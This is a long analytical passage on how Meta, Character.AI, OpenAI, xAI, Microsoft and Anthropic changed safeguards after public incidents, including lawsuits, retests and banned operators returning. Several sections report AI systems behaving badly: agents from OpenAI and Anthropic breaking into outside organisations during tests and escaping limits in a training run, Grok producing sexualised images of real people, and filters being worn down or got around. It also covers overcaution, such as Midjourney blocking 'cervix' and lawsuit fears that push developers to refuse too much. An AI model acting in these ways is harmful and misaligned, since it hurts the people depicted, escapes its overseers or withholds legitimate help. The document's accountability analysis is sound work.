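Software settings were the easiest safeguards to withdraw. Facebook could lower or raise them within hours, as it did on the day of the riot, and outsiders learned the details only from leaks. Staff were almost as easy to cut but much harder to replace, because departing teams took their knowledge of offenders with them. Written rules tended to last longer, perhaps because journalists notice when a company deletes one. Facebook's 2020 ban on the QAnon conspiracy movement lasted until 2026, when Meta said it would remove QAnon content only if it also contained signs of a threat. But a company can stop enforcing a rule without deleting it, so the rule's survival doesn't prove that it protected anyone.

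Safeguards required by law tended to last. Meta kept reporting child sexual abuse to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children while it cut back other enforcement, sending 1.7 million reports in the first quarter of 2025 and 2.6 million in the fourth. American law requires these reports, but hardly anyone campaigns for less enforcement against such images, so it is hard to tell how much of the continued reporting was due to the law and how much to public agreement.

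Fact-checking allows a better comparison, because Meta treated the same safeguard differently in two places. It ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, where no law required it. In the European Union, Meta was subject to the Digital Services Act and had also made commitments on disinformation. In its European report for late 2025, updated in June 2026, Meta says only that it is still evaluating whether to continue its existing practices. The law may have protected the programme, or Meta may have planned to change its home market first. The Oversight Board has agreed to advise Meta on extending Community Notes to other countries.

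The evidence for outside audits is weaker. Musk could dissolve Twitter's advisory council because it had no legal standing. Meta still responds to the Oversight Board's recommendations and says it has committed to carrying out 80% of them or exploring whether it can, but that count is generous because it includes recommendations Meta has only agreed to explore. The European Union's compulsory audits are harder to avoid, but they are too new to have gone through a long period of political indifference.

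Safeguards also lasted longer when keeping them did little harm to the company's business or removing them would have done a lot. Facebook kept new groups out of its recommendations but dropped restrictions that slowed the growth of groups more generally. But at X, the owner did not restore safeguards he disliked even after the company lost major advertisers.

These patterns come from two companies and three episodes, all of which involve American politics and often the same politicians. Details are public for only about a fifth of Facebook's 2020 emergency measures, and those may not be typical. The European fact-checking programme would be stronger evidence for the effect of law if Meta kept it for several years after it had a replacement ready.

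## How AI developers have changed safeguards after public incidents

AI developers usually change something within weeks of a scandal. The table shows the number of days from the first widely read report, or from a lawsuit, to a change in the product or in the company's work. It leaves out apologies and promises.

| Case | First report | What changed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing chat's behaviour in long conversations | 16 February 2023 | Limit of five questions per conversation | 1 |
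| Sexual images of Taylor Swift | 25 January 2024 | Microsoft closed gaps in its image tool | 4 |
| Character.AI and a 14-year-old's suicide | 22 October 2024 | Pop-up messages about a crisis line | 0 |
| The same case | 22 October 2024 | No open-ended chat for under-18s | 399 |
| Meta's chatbot guidelines | 14 August 2025 | Fewer topics and characters for teenagers | 15 |
| ChatGPT and a 16-year-old's suicide | 26 August 2025 | Parental controls | 34 |
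| Grok's sexualised images | 2 January 2026 | Image tool limited to paying subscribers | 7 |
| The same case | 2 January 2026 | Block on editing real people into revealing clothes | 12 |
| OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face | 16 July 2026 | OpenAI announced a pause in some training | 33 |

The fastest changes were mostly the smallest. Character.AI, for example, added pop-ups on the day the lawsuit was filed but took more than a year to stop the kind of conversations the lawsuit was about.

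### Microsoft's early fixes

In February 2023 Microsoft began testing a chatbot in its Bing search engine. During a long conversation, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft had already noticed that long conversations confused the model. The day after Roose's column appeared, Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 per day.

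Microsoft's limit on questions applied to every user and every subject, so users could not get around it by rewording a question. It was also easy to relax, and Microsoft raised it to six questions after four days and to 30 by June. The company may have improved the model in the meantime, so the increases did not necessarily make the system less safe.

Microsoft changed the safeguards on its image generator twice in early 2024, and the second fix was narrower. In January the news site 404 Media traced sexual images of Taylor Swift to a group that used the tool, and reported four days later that Microsoft had closed the gaps that allowed such images. In March CNBC published the warnings of Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer who had been telling the company since December that the tool produced violent and sexual images too easily. Microsoft then blocked several of the terms in CNBC's story,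 but other prompts from the same story still produced violent images when CNBC tested them.

### Meta's rules for conversations with children

Meta changed its chatbots twice in 2025 after reports by Jeff Horwitz, the journalist who had revealed its cross-check system. In April the *Wall Street Journal* published his finding that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with users who said they were children. After the newspaper shared its results with Meta, the company blocked sexual role-play with its main assistant for accounts registered to minors.

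In August, Horwitz, by then at Reuters, obtained the internal document that defined acceptable chatbot behaviour. It permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children, as he reported in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025). So the April story had changed what one assistant did for some accounts, but the written standard stayed in place for another four months.

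Meta's internal rules for its chatbots ran to more than 200 pages, according to Global News. Carozza and Nossel, the Oversight Board members who called AI companies' policies "paper-thin", were judging by Meta's published policies, which were much shorter. The internal rules were detailed enough to set a limit on how explicit a chatbot could be with a child. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek told Reuters that allowing a user to post troubling material is different from producing it. Meta's staff had written these rules for chatbots, whose words were the company's own output.

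Meta deleted the passages after Reuters sent its questions but before the story was published, as Zafar noted in *Meta Thought It Was Okay For Its AI Chatbot To Tell Kids*. Two weeks later, Meta began training its chatbots to avoid self-harm and romance in conversations with teenagers. It also limited teenagers to characters meant for education and creativity, excluding ones such as "Step Mom". A spokesperson called these "interim changes", according to The Decoder (2025). In January 2026, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to all its AI characters until a new version was ready.

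In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg that September, Senator Edward Markey (2025) said he had already written to warn Meta about its AI chatbots in September 2023. Whatever Meta did in response, the passages were still in its guidelines almost two years later. This fits Sophie Zhang's account of Facebook, in which a problem got attention once it became a "press fire".

### Character.AI and OpenAI after the lawsuits

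Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of them, killed himself. The day she sued, Character.AI announced a pop-up that would direct users to a suicide prevention line when they typed certain phrases, and a notice that would appear after an hour of use. It later added a separate model for teenagers and a weekly report for parents.

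In September 2025 two American advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, published a test of how well this worked. Adults using accounts registered to children talked to the characters for 50 hours and counted 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes. The groups campaign against such products and decided for themselves what counted as harmful. But even if they were wrong about nine out of ten, the rate would still be about one every 45 minutes.

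On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. This was a much more robust safeguard because it depended on knowing users' ages, not on software recognising a dangerous conversation. The company planned to estimate ages from users' behaviour and check when in doubt. A week later, Vykhrest wrote that Character.AI should have learned several versions earlier to build safety in. The company settled with Garcia in early 2026, according to Forum AI.

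Character.AI introduced the pop-ups at the time of the first lawsuit. The ban came a year later, after the company had faced more lawsuits from parents, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into chatbots and children, and a Senate bill to keep minors off such services. It is hard to say which of these pressures led to the ban.

OpenAI responded faster to a similar case. On 26 August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had discussed it with ChatGPT for months. OpenAI acknowledged the same day that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and it released parental controls on 29 September. Parents could link their account to their teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable, turn off some features and receive an alert if the teenager seemed at risk.

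Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* columnist, tested the controls within days. He got around them in about five minutes, and an alert about a worrying conversation took roughly a day to reach him. This was only one parent's test, but a day could be too long to wait in an emergency. The controls also protected only teenagers whose parents had set them up. Those teenagers may have been few, since only 1.8% of teenagers used Meta's optional "Take a Break" feature. In January 2026 OpenAI started using software to estimate users' ages and apply teenage settings by default, which covers many teenagers whose parents would never have set up the controls.

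OpenAI also published figures other than refusal counts. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of its roughly 800 million weekly users, or around 1.2 million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also said that an updated model behaved as intended in 91% of a set of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%.

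The 0.15% is similar to prevalence on a social network, but it measures how often users are in danger, so it would not fall if ChatGPT's answers got better. The other figure measures the answers, but only on conversations that OpenAI chose for their difficulty and judged by its own standards. OpenAI would provide a more informative figure if it took a random sample of real conversations in which someone is in danger and reported how often ChatGPT gave a harmful answer, ideally with outside clinicians as judges.

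Two weeks after OpenAI released the parental controls, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had restricted ChatGPT out of caution about mental health and could now relax the restrictions for most adults. Some users had complained that the chatbot had become less useful and enjoyable. OpenAI kept the separate protections for teenagers, the group the lawsuit had drawn attention to.

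### Grok's sexualised images

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is built into his social network X. In late December 2025, X users began asking it in public replies to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis or even less clothing. Some of the pictures were of children. By 2 January 2026 the international press was covering the story, and xAI called the problem an "isolated" lapse that it was urgently fixing, according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026).

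The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X once sued, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, before xAI's first restriction. It estimated that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

On 9 January, xAI limited image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers. The argument for this was that xAI has subscribers' payment details and can identify them more easily if they misuse the tool. Fortune (2026) reported that victims, regulators and experts did not consider this a solution. The limit would have reduced the number of images, since most users don't pay, but the people most determined to make them could buy a subscription.

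Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend, and on 12 January the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X. Two days later, X announced that it had "implemented technological measures" to stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing (Euronews, 2026). Indonesia and Malaysia later restored access after receiving assurances. The order of events suggests that the threat of losing markets mattered more than the first week of bad press, although xAI may already have been working on the stronger measures.

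Nine Reuters journalists then tested the new limits on photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, using made-up stories in which the person pictured had not agreed to the change. Reuters published the results on 3 February 2026 in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the detailed figures.

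| Dates of test | Requests | Sexualised images produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok that the person pictured was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had said they would use the image to degrade the person. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama produced no images in response to the same or nearly the same requests, so refusing them was possible with current technology.

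The fall from 82% to 67% may be due to chance. With so few requests, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in ten even if xAI had changed nothing between the two tests. X and xAI did not tell Reuters whether they had made any changes. It was often unclear why Grok failed to produce the requested image. It returned a message calling the request inappropriate in only seven of the 24 failures. In others it gave an error message, no answer, or pictures of different people.

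AI Forensics, a European non-profit, also found that Grok could still make sexualised images of individuals after 14 January. According to Euronews, most of the Grok images that AI Forensics analysed from mid-January showed nudity or sexual activity. Many of those images may have shown fictional adults, which xAI allows, so the Reuters test is better evidence about images of real people.

The new measures changed where the images appeared. They blocked sexualised images in Grok's public posts on X, and Reuters agreed that the flood there had stopped, but the limits on what people could make in private conversations with the chatbot were much weaker. Keeping the images out of public posts reduced the harm, because an image posted under a woman's own photograph humiliates her in front of her followers. But anyone could still make such an image in private and send it to her colleagues. The public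 posts were also the part that journalists and officials could see, and officials generally welcomed the announcement.

The European Commission was more cautious and opened its own investigation on 26 January. In early February, Ofcom said it was treating its case "as a matter of the highest priority". The reporters did not ask Grok for full nudity or sex acts, which American law treats more severely, so their results don't show whether it would have produced them.

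### Pauses after the agent incidents of 2026

In 2026 some companies responded to incidents by stopping work instead of adding a filter. The incidents involved agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

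On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September an agent in a training run got outside its limits again. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and then announced a pause on all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model planned for October.

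Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, some of them as early as April. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted cyber evaluations by outside parties and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Unlike a filter written in response to a news story, a pause covers failures that nobody has reported. It is also costly for the company, so there is reason to take it seriously but also to expect it to end. Its lasting value depends on what the company builds during the pause, and the September incident suggests that OpenAI's first set of changes was insufficient. Outsiders can repeat a journalist's requests to Grok, but they can't rerun OpenAI's training to see whether it is safer, so they have to rely on OpenAI or on evaluators it gives access to.

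### Whether companies fix only what was reported

The CNBC and Grok retests suggest that some fixes are narrow, but a proper test would compare results on published prompts with results on similar prompts the company has not seen. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 80 of 100 prompts that a newspaper has published, and to 80 of 100 similar prompts that a researcher has kept secret. After the company's fix, the chatbot gives harmful answers to 5 of the published prompts and 70 of the secret ones. The fix removed 75 failures from the first set and 10 from the second, so only about 13% of the improvement carried over to the secret prompts. If the newspaper retested only its own prompts, it would miss this difference and report that the fix had worked.

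The best-known comparison of this kind concerns software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. In February 2018, *Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, named Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ and showed that their products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test that August for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies the first study had not named.

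| Company | Named in 2018? | Error on darker-skinned women, first test | Error, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the study released new versions within seven months. Amazon and Kairos sold much the same product and could have read the study too, but their products were still making about as many mistakes as the named companies' products had made before. Publicity seems to have improved the named companies' products and had little effect on their competitors'.

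This comparison has gaps. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos earlier, so they may have improved from an even worse start. The named companies also got their results before publication, which may have helped as much as the embarrassment. Both tests used the same photographs of members of parliament, so the figures can't show how much of the improvement extended to other faces. Raji, Gebru and colleagues later warned in *Saving Face* (2020) that companies may fix the task an audit measures without fixing related ones.

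A safeguard can also work poorly on the kind of question that prompted it. In 2023 AI Forensics and the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch asked Microsoft's chatbot about elections in Switzerland and two German states, and found factual errors in about a third of its answers. They told Microsoft, which promised improvements, but a new sample a month later was little better. Microsoft then began blocking election questions. In 2024 AI Forensics tested the blocking for *(S)elected Moderation* and found that the chatbot, by then called Copilot, blocked about 90% of the questions in English but only 28% in German, although the original complaint had been largely about German elections.

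Google's Gemini blocked about 98% of such questions whatever the language, so consistent blocking was possible and Copilot's uneven blocking was a choice or an oversight. Blocking also withholds useful answers, and a voter who wants to know when polling stations open may be worse off for it. Both companies have since replaced their models, so this study describes only the earlier ones. The closest recent equivalent is the Reuters test of Grok. Its reporters wrote new requests instead of repeating the ones that had caused the scandal, but they had no results from before the fix to compare with.

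### What AI companies took over from platforms

AI companies hired people who had worked on trust and safety at social media companies. Besides Dave Willner, OpenAI hired Ben Nimmo, who had investigated influence operations at Meta and joined in early 2024. Nimmo had devised the Breakout Scale, which rates such operations from 1 to 6, with 1 for content that stays in one community on one platform. OpenAI and Anthropic now both use the scale in their reports.

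AI developers have adopted trust and safety tools from social media. Anthropic uses hash matching to find known images of child sexual abuse that users upload, and it reported 5,005 items to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the second half of 2025. Anthropic also says it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, and it lets account owners appeal bans.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
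|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |

The share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes. Either way, 42,000 is less than 0.4% of the bans, though appeals miss many mistakes, as they do on social media platforms. The ban total, like a platform's removal total, can mislead because one person can account for thousands of bans. It is also a poor measure of serious misuse. *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity over a whole year, which were only some of its cases.

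AI developers also adopted the practice of publishing threat reports from social media platforms. Facebook had issued regular reports on the networks of fake accounts it removed, and OpenAI began its own series in February 2024. By October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, according to OpenAI (2025). The companies also exchange leads. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how Meta's investigators pointed OpenAI to a Russian operation that was placing articles in African news media. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) drew on a tip from WhatsApp about a group of fraudsters in Cambodia.

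An AI developer can sometimes catch a propaganda operation earlier than a social network could, because it can see the posts as they are being written, before they are public. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French advertising agency that used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles. Anthropic banned the account before the sites had attracted much of a real audience. Such operations often fail even without a ban, so the ban may not fully explain why the audience was small.

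The developer also misses things that a platform would see. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps and talk to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and only someone who knew that the apps advertised their members as human could see the fraud. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed a serious illness.

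### Whether banned operators return

Some banned operators return quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a service that gave virologists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The operator returned within days and, within weeks, was using new subscriptions under new identities. The ban also led the operator to send the service's sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

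Larger operators keep accounts in reserve. Anthropic accuses people affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba of using Claude's answers to train Alibaba's own models. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. At its peak, the operation made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. At that rate, an account is useful even if it lasts only a day. The evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with Alibaba, but Anthropic had little reason to publicise how fast the traffic recovered.

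These operators lose less when an account is banned than the Islamic State supporters did on Twitter, because a chatbot account has no followers to win back. Several of the propagandists in Anthropic's report kept their standing instructions in files they reused across hundreds of sessions, and could presumably load these into a new account or another company's model. One man in Bangladesh who produced fake news rotated through 29 accounts. After banning the accounts, Anthropic wrote that it expected him to try again and had built software to recognise his habits.

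Banning accounts does even less against people who steal access. One political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so his activity was mixed in with theirs. Cancelling a stolen key cuts off both the thief and the customer, and the thief can look for another key.

OpenAI has also had repeat offenders. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports "recidivism" by an influence operation that probably came from Russia. In 2026 OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat offenders on OpenAI's service, and the tip led Anthropic to an operation in Kenya that was using Claude to write political posts in batches of 50. It is often hard to be sure that a new account belongs to a previous offender. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts on X that shared the same images as an operation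 OpenAI had exposed the previous October, but concludes that this isn't enough to prove a connection.

Refusals can also send people to other tools. A man linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. He later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that his colleagues had gone ahead with the campaign without its help. OpenAI says the wider operation involved at least hundreds of staff and also used Chinese models running on the operation's own computers.

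Some safeguards still worked when people came back. A researcher planning risky experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but filters on Anthropic's stronger models confined the work to its weakest models, which Anthropic estimates gave only limited help. Another group tried more than a dozen routes to a model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all failed. Both safeguards protected the model itself and did not depend on recognising a returning user.

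This evidence does not show how often banned operators return. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, so they probably include more than the usual share of persistent offenders. A company could publish the percentage of banned operators it detects again within 90 days, but that figure would miss everyone who came back unnoticed. It would also rise when detection improved, as Twitter's suspensions did when the company began looking harder for Islamic State supporters.

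## Where AI systems differ from social media platforms

AI companies have taken on people and methods from social media and face the same kind of returning offenders, but a chatbot isn't a social network. *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) compared the two on 21 features and found that they matched on 12. For example, both moderate content and hide how they reach decisions, but only a social network connects its users to one another. Appel concluded that, for regulation, most of the differences are matters of degree. That conclusion may be hasty, because liability, revenue and severity strongly affect whether a safeguard added after an incident does any good, and she mentions them only briefly, outside her list of features.

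### Liability for what a chatbot writes

Section 230 shields platforms from most lawsuits over what users post, but a chatbot's answer comes from the company's own system, so a person harmed by it has a better chance of getting a case to court. A lawsuit can last for years, which gives the company a reason to keep a safeguard working after reporters have lost interest.

Two rulings from March 2026 show how much authorship can matter. Both concerned Facebook advertisements for a pump-and-dump scheme, in which fraudsters talk up a share to get others to buy it, then sell their own. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) compares them. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and the court accepted Meta's Section 230 defence. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged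 that Meta's AI tool for advertisers had written some of the false statements, and the court rejected the defence. The court agreed that the tool would not have produced the words without the scammers' prompting, but held that the language was "still the creation of Meta".

By this reasoning, a platform is usually protected if a scammer writes his own advertisement for a flat that doesn't exist. If he types "nice flat, low rent" and the platform's software adds a sea view and a happy former tenant, the platform may be liable for the additions. The court still dismissed the Bouck plaintiffs' suit in June because federal securities law overrode their claims, so plaintiffs who get past Section 230 can still lose on other grounds.

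The best-known ruling on chatbots came in Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI over her son's suicide. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. The Star's *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments* (2025) reported that Judge Anne Conway refused on 21 May 2025. She was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage", according to Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*, although she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. She also kept Google in the case for its alleged part in developing the product. Futurism reported that she dismissed the claims of intentional infliction of emotional distress.

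Character.AI had also argued that product liability law, which holds makers responsible for defective products, didn't apply because a chatbot is a service. Conway allowed the product claims because they concerned features such as missing age checks rather than the ideas the chatbot expressed, according to Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, describes the product question as still open, since Conway ruled before anyone had presented evidence. Mealey's *Family Settles AI Chatbot Negligence Suit Against Character Technologies* reported in January 2026 that the judge had dismissed the case after a settlement, so there was no trial. The free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls Conway's First Amendment analysis "cursory" and points out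 that the company had no automatic right to an immediate appeal.

Other courts will have to decide what Conway left open. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported that a San Francisco judge had brought together 13 suits against OpenAI, including the one by Adam Raine's parents. In April a federal judge allowed another suit, over a man who killed his mother and himself, to proceed, but decided only that similar state cases were no reason to stop it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026)). According to Taylor, Friedman and Matelis's *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (2026), eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable people at risk. New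 Mexico used a similar approach against Meta.

OpenAI's defence is clearest in Florida, where it faces suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that ChatGPT isn't a product and that a chatbot's maker isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

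*Suicides, Settlements and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, from the Washington think tank AEI, explains why the companies may yet win. If the First Amendment protects chatbot output, most of these claims, including negligence, would probably fail unless the plaintiff could meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement to violence. A family also has to show that the chatbot was a cause of the suicide, since many things contribute to one. The First Amendment argument has some force when a chatbot repeats facts from an encyclopedia, but it is harder to apply to a missing age check, which expresses no idea.

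Developers can also try to pass responsibility to users. In July 2026, xAI sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, while defending suits that blamed xAI for what Grok produced. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as the first case of its kind. The lawsuit may deter other users, but it doesn't stop Grok from complying with similar requests.

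Even successful lawsuits may protect some people better than others. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after ChatGPT allegedly planned how she could come off her medication over 25 days. Her parents point out that OpenAI's published rules for its models treat refusing to reproduce copyrighted text as a rule users can't override, while its guidance on medical advice carries less authority (IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*). OpenAI has not yet answered in court. YouTube likewise gave its best protection to large copyright owners.

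But a firm rule against all advice about medication would also block answers to harmless questions, such as whether to take a tablet with food. OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, and many of them have harmless questions like this. Fear of lawsuits gives developers a reason to refuse too many requests, just as it gives platforms a reason to remove too much content.

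Authorship therefore probably helps reactive safeguards last, as long as courts keep allowing these suits. It helps most when the harm leaves a grieving family and a record of the conversation. It helps less when a chatbot writes a scammer's messages, because a tenant who loses a deposit to the scam will probably never learn that a chatbot was involved.

### Control over every answer

A platform that changes a rule has to find the posts that break it. Just Security notes that a new rule can take months to work because the company has to retrain its human moderators, and adjusting older classifiers is slow too. An AI developer can change a model or its filters once, and the change applies to everyone who uses it. Appel adds that chatbots usually apply moderation before the user sees anything, while platforms mostly act after publication.

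Reactive safeguards have an advantage in AI systems that they lack on social media platforms. Facebook had to keep blocking altered copies of the Christchurch video. A developer whose model gives dangerous advice has no such copies to track down, except for the answers people have already saved.

However, a company that can change its system quickly may still wait to do so. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model that critics considered too agreeable, from its consumer app on 13 February 2026. That was a day after Wan died and more than five months after the Raines sued. OpenAI had introduced parental controls and other protections in the meantime, but it could have withdrawn the model at any point in those months.

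A mistake in a safeguard that applies to a whole AI system affects every user, while a social media moderator who misjudges a post affects only that post. Gahntz describes how Midjourney, an image generator, tried to prevent sexual pictures by banning words for parts of the reproductive system. Anyone who typed "cervix" got no image, presumably including people making a diagram for a biology class.

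Uniformity can help attackers as well. If each of a platform's moderators independently misses one scam in ten, a fraudster who gets an advertisement past one moderator has only a 10% chance of getting it past the next. If he finds wording that gets past a chatbot's filter, it will often work again, both for him and for anyone he shares it with. Testers who adapt their attacks still defeat current defences. A developer's control over its system makes a gap easier to close once the developer knows about it, so how the developer finds out matters a lot.

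### Who can see the harm

A thousand people might see a fake rental advertisement on social media, and any of them could report it or send it to a newspaper. When a chatbot helps write the advertisement, only the fraudster sees the conversation, and the fraudster won't complain. A user in distress may not complain either, because they may not realise that the chatbot's answers are making things worse.

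Press coverage gives less warning of problems with chatbots than with social networks, because private conversations usually become public only after something has gone badly wrong. For example, LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) describes a boy's questions to ChatGPT about Stoicism and, later, about ending his life. The public learned of these because his parents sued. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar conversations ended without a death. Sophie Zhang's account of Facebook showed how little attention a problem can get when no reporter has noticed it.

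Mistaken refusals are also hard to see. Someone whose post disappears from Facebook usually knows it, but Appel notes that a model may give a blander answer without explaining why, so the user may never learn that anything is missing. AI companies therefore hear less than platforms do from people whom a safeguard has wrongly restricted, and excessive caution could last a long time before anyone measures it.

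An AI developer could know much more about how people misuse its service than WhatsApp does about its own. Neither outsiders nor WhatsApp can read a private message there, so the company has to rely on reports from recipients and on signs such as how many messages an account sends. Meta also gave up some of its ability to find abuse on Messenger when it encrypted the service by default. A chatbot conversation is just as hidden from outsiders, but the developer's computers have to process the text to answer it. A developer that overlooks a dangerous conversation therefore usually had the text.

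Access to a user's conversations doesn't ensure that a company makes the right decision about the account, if the allegations in a suit against OpenAI are true. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) reproduces part of the complaint, by a woman whose former boyfriend was stalking her. She alleges that in August 2025 OpenAI's software flagged his account for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons" and closed it. According to her complaint, the account contained conversations with titles such as "Violence list expansion", but an employee who reviewed it the next day decided that closing it had been a mistake and restored it.

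She reported him to OpenAI that November. She says the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but took no action. Police arrested him in January 2026, and she sued in April after learning that he would be released. A judge then ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The emergency order did not decide whether her claims are accurate. If they are, the software detected the danger and a person misclassified the case, the kind of failure that Dave Willner thinks causes most bad moderation.

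Lawsuits like hers may lead cautious lawyers to prefer fewer flags, because a flag in OpenAI's records is evidence that the company knew of the danger. But the Habibs accuse OpenAI of failing to act although it could technically flag dangerous conversations, so not checking for them also carries a legal risk.

Chatbots are easier to investigate than platforms in one respect. A journalist can't easily see what Facebook shows a teenager in Honduras, but she can open a chatbot, type a request and publish the answer. The Reuters reporters who tested Grok needed only their own photographs. This kind of testing works well for short requests but much less well for the conversations that have led to lawsuits, because those lasted weeks or months and the chatbot's replies depended on what the user had said before.

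### Subscriptions, business customers and advertisements

Most of the pressure that changed YouTube came from advertisers, so it matters who pays AI companies. In May 2024 Sam Altman called advertising a "last resort" for OpenAI. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI to Show Ads in ChatGPT for Logged-In U.S. Adults* (2026), by January 2026 the company had decided to show ads to American adults on ChatGPT's free plan and on Go, its cheap subscription. Tests began in February.

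OpenAI's advertising business has grown quickly. OpenAI announced on 31 August, in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), that advertising was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that about 20,000 advertisers had run campaigns by late August. By 21 October the number had passed 100,000, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

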